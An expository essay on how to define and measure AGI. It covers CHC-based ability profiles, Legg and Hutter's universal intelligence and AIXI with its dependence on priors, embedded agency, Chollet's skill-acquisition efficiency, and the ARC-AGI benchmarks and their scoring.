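*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-wrote, uses CHC to set such a level. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The framework has ten abilities drawn from CHC, each worth 10 points out of 100. It leaves out touch and movement to assess the mind rather than the sensors or motors. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

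| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words into alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
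| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which makes it resemble the expert who can no longer learn. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers compensate for this weakness by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as all the code for a project. They expect this to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience, and warn that such workarounds can make a system look more general than it is.

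Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best material available and companies can't simply train on the answers. The scores therefore depend on judgement, and two testers may give the same model different scores. Their website gives results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figures don't show how the systems of late 2026 would do.

A score of 100 is also a demanding standard, since it represents a person who has mastered all ten areas. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes an opposing view in the dispute over whether AGI has already arrived, which is that universal mastery is an unrealistic requirement because no one can do every cognitive task.

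#### Whether strengths should make up for gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the ten scores together, because strength in one area can then make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Suppose one system scores 90 and 10 on two abilities and another scores 50 on both. Both systems have an ordinary average of 50. The first system's geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two scores, is only 30, and its harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to low scores, is 18. The second system's geometric and harmonic means are both 50.

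Fourati treats these three as points on a continuous range of averages, and takes the mean of the results from harmonic to ordinary. This measure lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point higher than GPT-5's total in the table.

The new measure is awkward to use when a score is zero. One zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, one millionth. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and with this replacement its geometric mean is 16%. A replacement a thousand times larger would roughly double that result, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. There is no psychological reason to prefer either replacement. Raising the storage score from 0 to 30% would add only 3 points to the ordinary average but would raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

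Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a test depends on how hard its designers made the questions, so two percentages can be close by coincidence.

Fourati is right that the ordinary average hides gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and so have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. An average hides less about a person because human abilities tend to be correlated. For a machine, which gaps matter should depend on its purpose. A table-clearing robot needs vision for almost everything it does but can manage without musical judgement, and neither formula accounts for this.

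#### Whether the scores mean the same thing

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic problem of whether a test adapted from human psychology measures the same property in a machine. Psychologists have checked their tests on people, which doesn't show what the tests measure in machines. McCarthy's point about repeating digits applies here, because digit span is informative about a child due to correlations found in people, and these need not hold for machines.

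Tests designed for humans may also omit qualities that matter more in machines. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) want evaluators to record whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it gives way to a user who is confident but wrong. Two models with the same CHC profile could differ greatly on both.

A designer who borrows a human test therefore has to validate it again on machines. To find out whether a score for on-the-spot reasoning indicates how well a robot will cope with unfamiliar tables, she can test robots of the same generation on both and see whether those with higher scores break fewer dishes. She should choose robots with similar cameras, because a better camera could improve both results.

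## Defining intelligence as success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for an absolute measure of intelligence that could apply to a person, a dog or a robot. IQ scores compare people with each other, and a score that compared machines in the same way would change whenever somebody built better ones. Legg and Hutter began with their informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and replaced each phrase with mathematics. They call the result *universal intelligence*.

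### From a sentence to a sum

The agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation o and a reward r, and the agent responds with an action a, which produces a history

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each possible action after any history. The environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. Neither description covers what happens inside the agent.

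Legg and Hutter express goals as reward because a tester can't explain a task in words to a dog, or to most machines. The tester instead sets the task by deciding what earns reward. This approach assumes that reward can express the goals that matter, which some researchers dispute.

To turn "ability to achieve" into a number, Legg and Hutter had to weigh early rewards against late ones. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails 900 to 936. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, for instance by multiplying them by 0.95 for each cycle of delay. An agent with that discount rate has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead allow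 only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The *value* V of policy π in environment μ is the agent's expected total reward there, so it lies between 0 and 1.

They illustrate the framework with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. To keep the total reward within the limit, suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing "one" has a value of 0.5, and always guessing "two" has a value of 0.25. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, the values change to 0.32 and 0.64. An agent that guesses "one" for three rounds and then switches to "two" gets 0.875 × 0.32 + 0.125 × 0.64 = 0.36. It has learned the better guess, but the rewards shrink so fast that switching adds only 0.04 to the value of always guessing "one". In this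 framework, the environment determines how much patience is worth.

The "wide range" consists of every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Coin tosses qualify, because a program can calculate the chance of heads even though it can't predict the next toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all problems equally, don't apply to the measure.

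### Measuring simplicity by the length of a program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than 10 bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have such a program. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is roughly the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities.

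Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, which is therefore 2^(−K(μ)). This is also the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

over all the environments. The programs follow a convention that no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

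Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, followed by 58, but 58 counts as a wrong answer. If preferring simple explanations is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should reward it on average.

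A more intelligent agent needn't do better in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets every note to which they answer yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who answers yes to the 13th. A sensible player will have learned to say yes by then and will be shot, while one who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The weights limit the influence of such cases, since a rule with an arbitrary exception usually takes a longer program than the same rule without it.

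A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. It could contain many intricate details and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns which world the agent is in, including the parts that don't affect the reward.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises Υ is *AIXI*. Hutter had defined it in 2000, and he and Legg derived the measure from it. In every cycle, AIXI weights all computable environments by their simplicity and by how well they predicted the history so far. It then works through every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

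Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K in general. To show that a program is the shortest one for a string, someone has to rule out every shorter program. Some of these may run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Even if K were known, planning would take far too much computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses, each cycle can go 100 ways, and the next 20 cycles can go 10⁴⁰ ways.

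Legg and Hutter defend an incomputable definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. A random sequence has no regularity of any kind, which no finite set of tests can prove. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the strong definition and look for better tests. To test intelligence, one could generate programs at random, run the agent in the environments they describe, and weight each score by the length of its program.

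The closest thing to a working test that they describe is José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time. One question, with a complexity of 9, is to find the next letter in a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Another, with a complexity of 14, is to find the next letter in c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the answer is d). Researchers have given the test to people, with plausible results. But it tests only the ability to spot patterns, and a robot can be good at that and still be bad at physical tasks such as carrying plates.

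### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to score lower than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue is useless outside chess, and chess gets little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. But a specialist can sometimes outscore a generalist. Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, giving them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0.1 in the others gets a weighted total of about 0.27, while a generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets about 0.24.

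| | First environment | Second | Third | Specialist's total | Generalist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computer | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.266 | 0.244 |
| Different computer | 5 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.069 | 0.244 |

On the original computer, the specialist wins because its one good environment is the simplest. On a different computer, the shortest programs for the three environments might be 5, 3 and 2 bits long. The specialist's total then falls to 1/32 + 0.1 × (1/8 + 1/4) = 0.069, and the generalist wins easily, even though neither agent has changed. Program lengths can differ because computers have different built-in instructions. If one had an instruction for "play chess", the program for a chess environment would be very short.

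The choice of computer matters much less for Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal computer can run another's programs using a translator, so switching computers adds at most the length of the translator, however long the string. A few extra bits hardly matter when comparing a trillion zeros with a trillion random digits. In the measure of intelligence, however, K is an exponent, so the differences of up to 3 bits between program lengths in the table change the weights by up to a factor of 8.

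Legg and Hutter knew that a different computer could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the computer was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that without a restriction like this, the effect can be arbitrarily large.

#### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy, the main proof in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a set of weights, called a *dogmatic prior*, that makes AIXI follow that policy. For example, the policy could be "stay in the charging dock", with an expected value of 0.2 under the ordinary weights.

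1. Take the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments. Add one further environment, which behaves exactly like the mixture for as long as the agent stays in the dock. If the agent ever leaves, it gives zero reward forever.
2. Give the added environment a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture a weight of 0.05. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior. A computer exists that corresponds to it.
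3. While the agent stays in the dock, the added environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations. No observation can therefore favour one over the other, and their probabilities stay at 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91 and 0.05 ÷ 0.55 = 0.09.
4. If the agent stays, it can expect 0.2. If it leaves, it has a 91% chance of getting nothing and a 9% chance of getting at most 1, so it can expect at most 0.09.
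5. AIXI therefore stays in the dock, even if clearing tables would in fact have earned it 0.9.

AIXI would abandon the policy only if the policy's expected future reward were very low, below 0.1 with these numbers. The new computer is also similar to the old one, since by Leike and Hutter's bound it needs at most 4 extra bits to run the old computer's programs.

An AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score close to the lowest possible value under the original weights. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score close to the highest if the weights are chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter can also give a particular AIXI a low score by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after the first action that AIXI would take, and full reward after any other first action.

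Prediction doesn't have this problem. For Ray Solomonoff's predictor, which weights programs in the same way, changing the computer adds at most a constant number of errors on any computable sequence. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so a false hypothesis soon loses its influence, but the agent in the dock never takes the step that would show the threat to be false. AIXI can still fail at a prediction task if it treats its predictions as actions to plan. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets one bit in three right, it would do worse than random guessing. It avoids this only if it maximizes just the next reward, because the threat then has no effect.

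#### What survives

One reply is that these computers are contrived and a natural one wouldn't have such strange biases, but nobody has managed to say which computers are natural. Markus Müller tried to rank computers by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could also require short translators to and from a standard computer, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody would still have to choose the standard.

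Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that does this. Its average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation, whichever computer defines its weights. But it has to take exploratory actions that it predicts will be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference, because every action is then as good as any other.

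An evaluator also can't avoid choosing weights by accepting only comparisons that hold under all of them. An agent that scores 0.7 in all three environments in the table beats the generalist whatever the program lengths, but no agent has this kind of advantage over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that if two policies ever choose differently, then for each policy some environment gives it full reward from then on and gives the other nothing, so neither can do at least as well as the other in every environment.

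"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. A universal intelligence score is exact once someone has chosen the reference computer, which determines the weight of each environment. The measure is still useful to a designer who tests robots in 200 simulated restaurants, provided she publishes the restaurants and their weights. She can also report how much the weights would have to change to reverse the result. In the table, the specialist wins whenever the first environment has more than five ninths (about 56%) of the total weight. That environment has 62% of the weight on the original computer and 8% on the other.

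### Whether simple worlds are more likely

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that a simpler environment is more likely to be the true one. They argue that scientists find both simplicity and complexity in the world, from particles and planets to people and nations. They accept that simplicity can be a useful standard for algorithms, and cite an argument from learning theory that justifies it without assuming that the truth is simple.

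They also complain that people interpret "simplicity" very differently. Kolmogorov complexity gives the word a precise meaning, but only after someone has chosen a computer, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much depends on that choice. They also criticize Occam's razor for making scientists commit to one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. That criticism applies less well to Legg and Hutter's sum, which keeps every environment and only gives the complex ones less weight.

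Dominitz and Manski are most concerned with missing data, a problem that collecting more data in the same way doesn't fix. Suppose a restaurant asks 100 diners about its robot, and 45 of the 60 who reply are satisfied. The simplest assumption is that the other 40 are similar, which puts satisfaction at 75%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. If the restaurant asked 1,000 diners and the same share replied, the range would be just as wide. The agent in the charging dock has a similar problem, because it never observes what would have happened if it had left. In both cases the prior determines the answer, because there is no evidence to correct it.

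A defender of the measure could treat the weights as a convention for scoring agents, without claiming that simple worlds are more probable. That seems safer, but predicting a high-scoring agent's success in a real restaurant would then require separate evidence.

### The cost of computing

Universal intelligence doesn't depend on how much computing an agent does, and Legg and Hutter intended this. They argue that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them, and if someone found a way around the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They would count even Block's table of stored answers as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments. However, an agent that learns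 from few observations scores higher on the measure, because slow learners lose reward.

Leike and Hutter later proved that a table can get arbitrarily close to the maximum when later rewards count for less and less. The table only has to store what AIXI would do for the first k steps, with k large enough that the remaining rewards hardly matter. The proof shows that such a table exists but does not provide a practical way to fill it in.

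The omission is more serious for an engineer, because an agent built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never act, as Orseau and Ring note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They contrast it with *bounded optimality*, which Stuart Russell defined in 1995. Russell starts with a particular machine and gives its program a fixed amount of time for each step. If the program hasn't produced an action by then, the machine takes a default one. The best program is the one that gets the best results under those conditions.

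Suppose one program for the table-clearing robot breaks 2% of items but needs 3 seconds to choose each movement, while another breaks 5% and needs 1 second. If the robot has 2 seconds to choose each movement, the first program never finishes in time, so the second is better. On a processor twice as fast, the first program needs 1.5 seconds and is the better one. This standard also depends on a computer, but one that the designer can buy and measure.

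### Putting the agent inside its environment

In both Legg and Hutter's measure and Russell's, the environment can affect the agent only by sending it observations and rewards. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but can't be hurt by anything in the game. A real robot working in a restaurant is part of its environment, so soup can get into its circuits and an engineer can replace its software. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that doesn't account for such changes to its computer or memory may behave very riskily.

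They remove the separation in two steps. First they store the agent's program and memory in the environment, which can then overwrite them. Then they let the environment run the program as well. The agent becomes a pattern of bits in a larger computation, and gets as much computing as its surroundings provide. The value of a history of such patterns is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

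Here πₜ is the agent's whole state at step t, and the sum runs over all the states it might have next. The term ρ is the probability that the environment produces a given state, u is the usefulness of the history up to that point, and γₜ is the weight on rewards at that step. The designer chooses only the initial program, up to some maximum length, and the best program is the one with the highest value.

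Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it, so a successful agent may have to detect and avoid them.

The Game of Life example also shows that a high score need not reflect intelligence. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes if nothing hits it, so on an empty grid, an agent consisting of such a block would get a perfect score without doing anything. Whether the score reflects intelligence therefore depends on what else is likely to be on the grid, which is part of ρ. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework gives no method for calculating ρ, and quotes Orseau and Ring's admission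 that "we greatly lack insight" into it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

A further difficulty is that an agent able to rewrite itself can justify putting off an important task forever if it reasons naively about its future versions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) summarises work in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares modelled such an agent in formal logic. They considered the embedded framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one.

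#### Agents that predict themselves

Researchers in 2025 tried to keep more of AIXI's mathematics. The obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail in a very simple environment where the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. A person would notice this rule almost at once, but for some sequences of actions the agent's predictions never converge to it. However, the failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent itself would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 also removes the problem in deterministic environments.

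*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a larger theory on self-prediction. Its agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each containing the agent itself and any other agents, and give more weight to simpler universes. For the predictions to converge on the truth, the real universe has to be among those the agent considers. This is hard to arrange when agents predict one another, because each must model something that is modelling it. The paper solves this problem with *reflective oracles*, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

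Self-prediction can change what an agent does. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as separate from its twin's will defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the twin does, and both end up with 1. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of its twin's expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, and an evaluator who scores agents on such games has to decide whether to count it as rational.

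Self-prediction doesn't solve the earlier problems. An agent that uses reflective oracles still has no limit on its computing, as Wyeth and Hutter say of an earlier version of AIXI that relied on them. A preference for simple universes also still requires choosing a reference computer. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that if the environment is itself a universal computer that runs the agent, it can serve as the reference. That makes the choice less arbitrary for an agent in a known simulation, but it helps less in the physical world, because nobody knows what program that world corresponds to.

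### Counting success in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed *optimisation power*, a measure that needs no reference computer. It is based on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Each halving of that share adds one bit. If the robot could have left a table in 1,024 equally likely arrangements, and none of the others is as good as the one it achieved, the share is 1 in 1,024 and the robot gets 10 bits. If 256 of the arrangements, including its own, are at least as good, it gets 2 bits.

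The two measures differ most where success is easy. In an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, every agent has a value of 1, including one that acts at random. Every outcome is equally good, so the optimisation power is 0 bits. But optimisation power uses only the order of the outcomes, so a robot that saves the last teaspoon might gain several bits for an improvement that adds 0.01 to its reward.

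Optimisation power depends on how the evaluator counts outcomes. Suppose she distinguishes four places where the broken glass could land, so that each of the 1,023 worse outcomes becomes four. The robot's success is now 1 outcome in 4,093 and scores 12 bits, although the robot has done nothing different. Luck can also produce a high score, since an agent that picks one of the original 1,024 outcomes at random has one chance in 1,024 of getting the full 10 bits. The evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by averaging over many tables and tasks, but then she has to decide how much weight to give each task.

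## Defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Universal intelligence and optimisation power both score what an agent achieves, regardless of how much its designers built into it. If an engineer knows which restaurants will be in a test, she can store a plan for each one, and her robot may get a high score without learning anything. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that experimenters can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in the right priors or supplying unlimited training data. Skill produced this way is poor evidence of how the system would perform on other tasks. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks relative to the priors and experience it uses.

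In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which could have helped them learn many other things. A chess program may play well without any such ability, because its programmers worked out how to play and wrote it down. On this account, the program is a product of their intelligence and needn't have any of its own. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

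He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people want the system to do only the task exactly as specified. A robot that will stay in one restaurant only has to be good there. Learning efficiency matters if the owner will move the robot to kitchens its designer didn't plan for.

### Chollet's formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's formula for a system's intelligence is

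I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G ÷ (P + E)].

The average covers a *scope*, the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems. The scope might be clearing tables in any restaurant, or everything a person can learn to do. The threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as success on a task, and ω is a weight that puts different tasks on a common scale. A *curriculum*, C, is a course of training that brings the system up to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum.

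Chollet defines the other three terms using the shortest program that reaches the threshold, which he calls a solution. The solution's length in bits is its Kolmogorov complexity.

*Priors*, P, are the share of the solution that the system has before training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits and the system's initial state would save a programmer 200 of them, P is 0.2.

*Experience*, E, is the total useful new information in the training data, again as a share of the solution's length. At each step, the total includes only information that the data could add to the system's current state. An example that repeats an earlier lesson therefore counts only if the system has not yet learned that lesson.

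*Generalisation difficulty*, G, is the share of the solution still missing given the system's initial state and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If that program also passes the test, G is 0, because the task requires no generalisation. If passing the test requires much that the examples don't show, G is close to 1.

Suppose three systems each reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a 1,000-bit solution. The weight ω is 1, and each system has only one possible curriculum.

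| System | Examples | P | E | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Slow learner | 10 million | 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 10.2 = 0.0044 |
| Hand-written program | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner gets 30 useful bits from each example, or 300 in all, and must generalise to get the other half of the solution. The slow learner's examples cover nearly every situation in the test, which leaves little to generalise. It also absorbs so little from each example that the same lessons keep counting as new, adding up to 10,000 bits. It used a million times as many examples as the fast learner, but its score is only about 200 times lower because most of those examples contained very little that was new to it. Even if it had absorbed each lesson the first time, so that E was only 0.75, it would have scored 0.047. The hand-written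 program performs equally well but scores zero.

Nobody can calculate P, E or G exactly, because all three depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable. Nobody can compute the sum over curricula either, since that would require listing every course of training that would work and knowing how likely each one is. A tester can measure whether a system reaches the threshold, but she has to choose the scope and the weights herself, as she did for universal intelligence. In practice, the best she can do is compare systems with similar priors on tasks new to all of them, and give each the same few examples.

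The formula also has no term for computing time. Chollet separately discusses efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as other things one might measure.

### What Wang's definition excludes

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating with ...". Such a system has finite computing power, must handle new tasks that can arrive at any time with a deadline, and can't restrict what its experience will contain.

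Wang's and Chollet's definitions differ on a program that learns by exhaustive search. Given ten examples, it tries programs from shortest to longest until one fits them all. It needs very little data and no knowledge of the task, so it could score highly under Chollet's formula. But there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Wang's definition excludes both this program and AIXI because they work only with unlimited time.

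Wang's definition also seems to exclude a puzzle solver that resets itself after every puzzle. The solver may learn efficiently from the examples within each puzzle, which is what Chollet's formula measures. But it will respond the same way if given the same puzzle again, so Wang would call it instinctive.

Wang's definition doesn't specify how fast a system must adapt. A robot that needs ten million tables to learn what another learns from ten could still satisfy it. The definition is therefore more useful for deciding what kind of machine to build than for ranking the machines once they are built.

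### From the formula to a set of puzzles

Along with the formula, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to delete every shape except the largest.

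The test replaces terms that nobody can calculate with conditions that a designer can control. The tasks rely only on *core knowledge*, which people acquire very early in life, such as elementary geometry and the idea that objects persist. Every task has a different rule and only a few examples. If two test-takers have the same core knowledge and see the same examples, a difference in their scores should reflect how well they generalise.

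Entrants soon found ways to solve some of the tasks without learning new skills efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, reports that the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of operations its authors had written by hand. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with models that adjusted themselves to each task's examples before answering.

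In March 2025, the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose rules take several steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the original test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each task and at least two of them solved it. The winning team in 2025 scored 24% with a small model it had trained on artificially generated tasks. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

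The foundation believes that training on similar tasks produced part of this progress. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover most kinds of rule in the test. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This strongly suggests that its training included ARC material, though it doesn't show how much that contributed to its score.

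### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games on a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has no time limit for choosing. The player is not told the controls, the rules or how to win. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a game called ls20, in which the player moves through a maze and stepping on a switch changes an icon elsewhere on the screen.

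The foundation divides the player's task into four components. *Exploration* is acting to get information, such as pressing each key to see what moves. *Modelling* is turning the observations into a general account of how the game works, such as that the switch controls the icon. *Goal-setting* is working out which future state to aim for. *Planning and execution* is finding a route to that state and changing the route when something unexpected happens.

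Goal-setting here means discovering what counts as a win, which the designers have already fixed. This is narrower than its meaning in the dispute over whether intelligence includes judging goals, since a player who decided that winning wasn't worthwhile would score nothing.

Designers also had to keep the games different from one another. As a practical test, they asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, in which case the games were probably too similar. This test roughly compares Kolmogorov complexities, using programs people have written instead of the shortest possible ones.

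Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves them all.

### Scoring by the number of actions

For each level, the scorer divides the human number of actions by the system's number and squares the result. The human number is the median among people who completed that level on their first attempt. If the human number is 10 and the system took 20 actions, the level earns (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. Without the squaring, it would earn 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. The test software stops a run at about five times the typical human number, where a level would be worth about 4%.

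Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth, and fails the last. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%.

A system can earn extra credit for using fewer actions than people, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is inconsistent about how much. Its text limits a level's score to 115%, but its equation limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. Banwait gives the formula with the 115% limit on the squared ratio. Under either limit, extra credit can't make up for unfinished levels, because a system that completes only the first three of five levels can't score above 6 ÷ 15, or 40%, for that game.

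### From half a percent to 99.9%

The table shows results on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish but uses to test commercial models over the internet.

| Date | Model | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's own | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's own | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's own | 30.2% |
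| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's own | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

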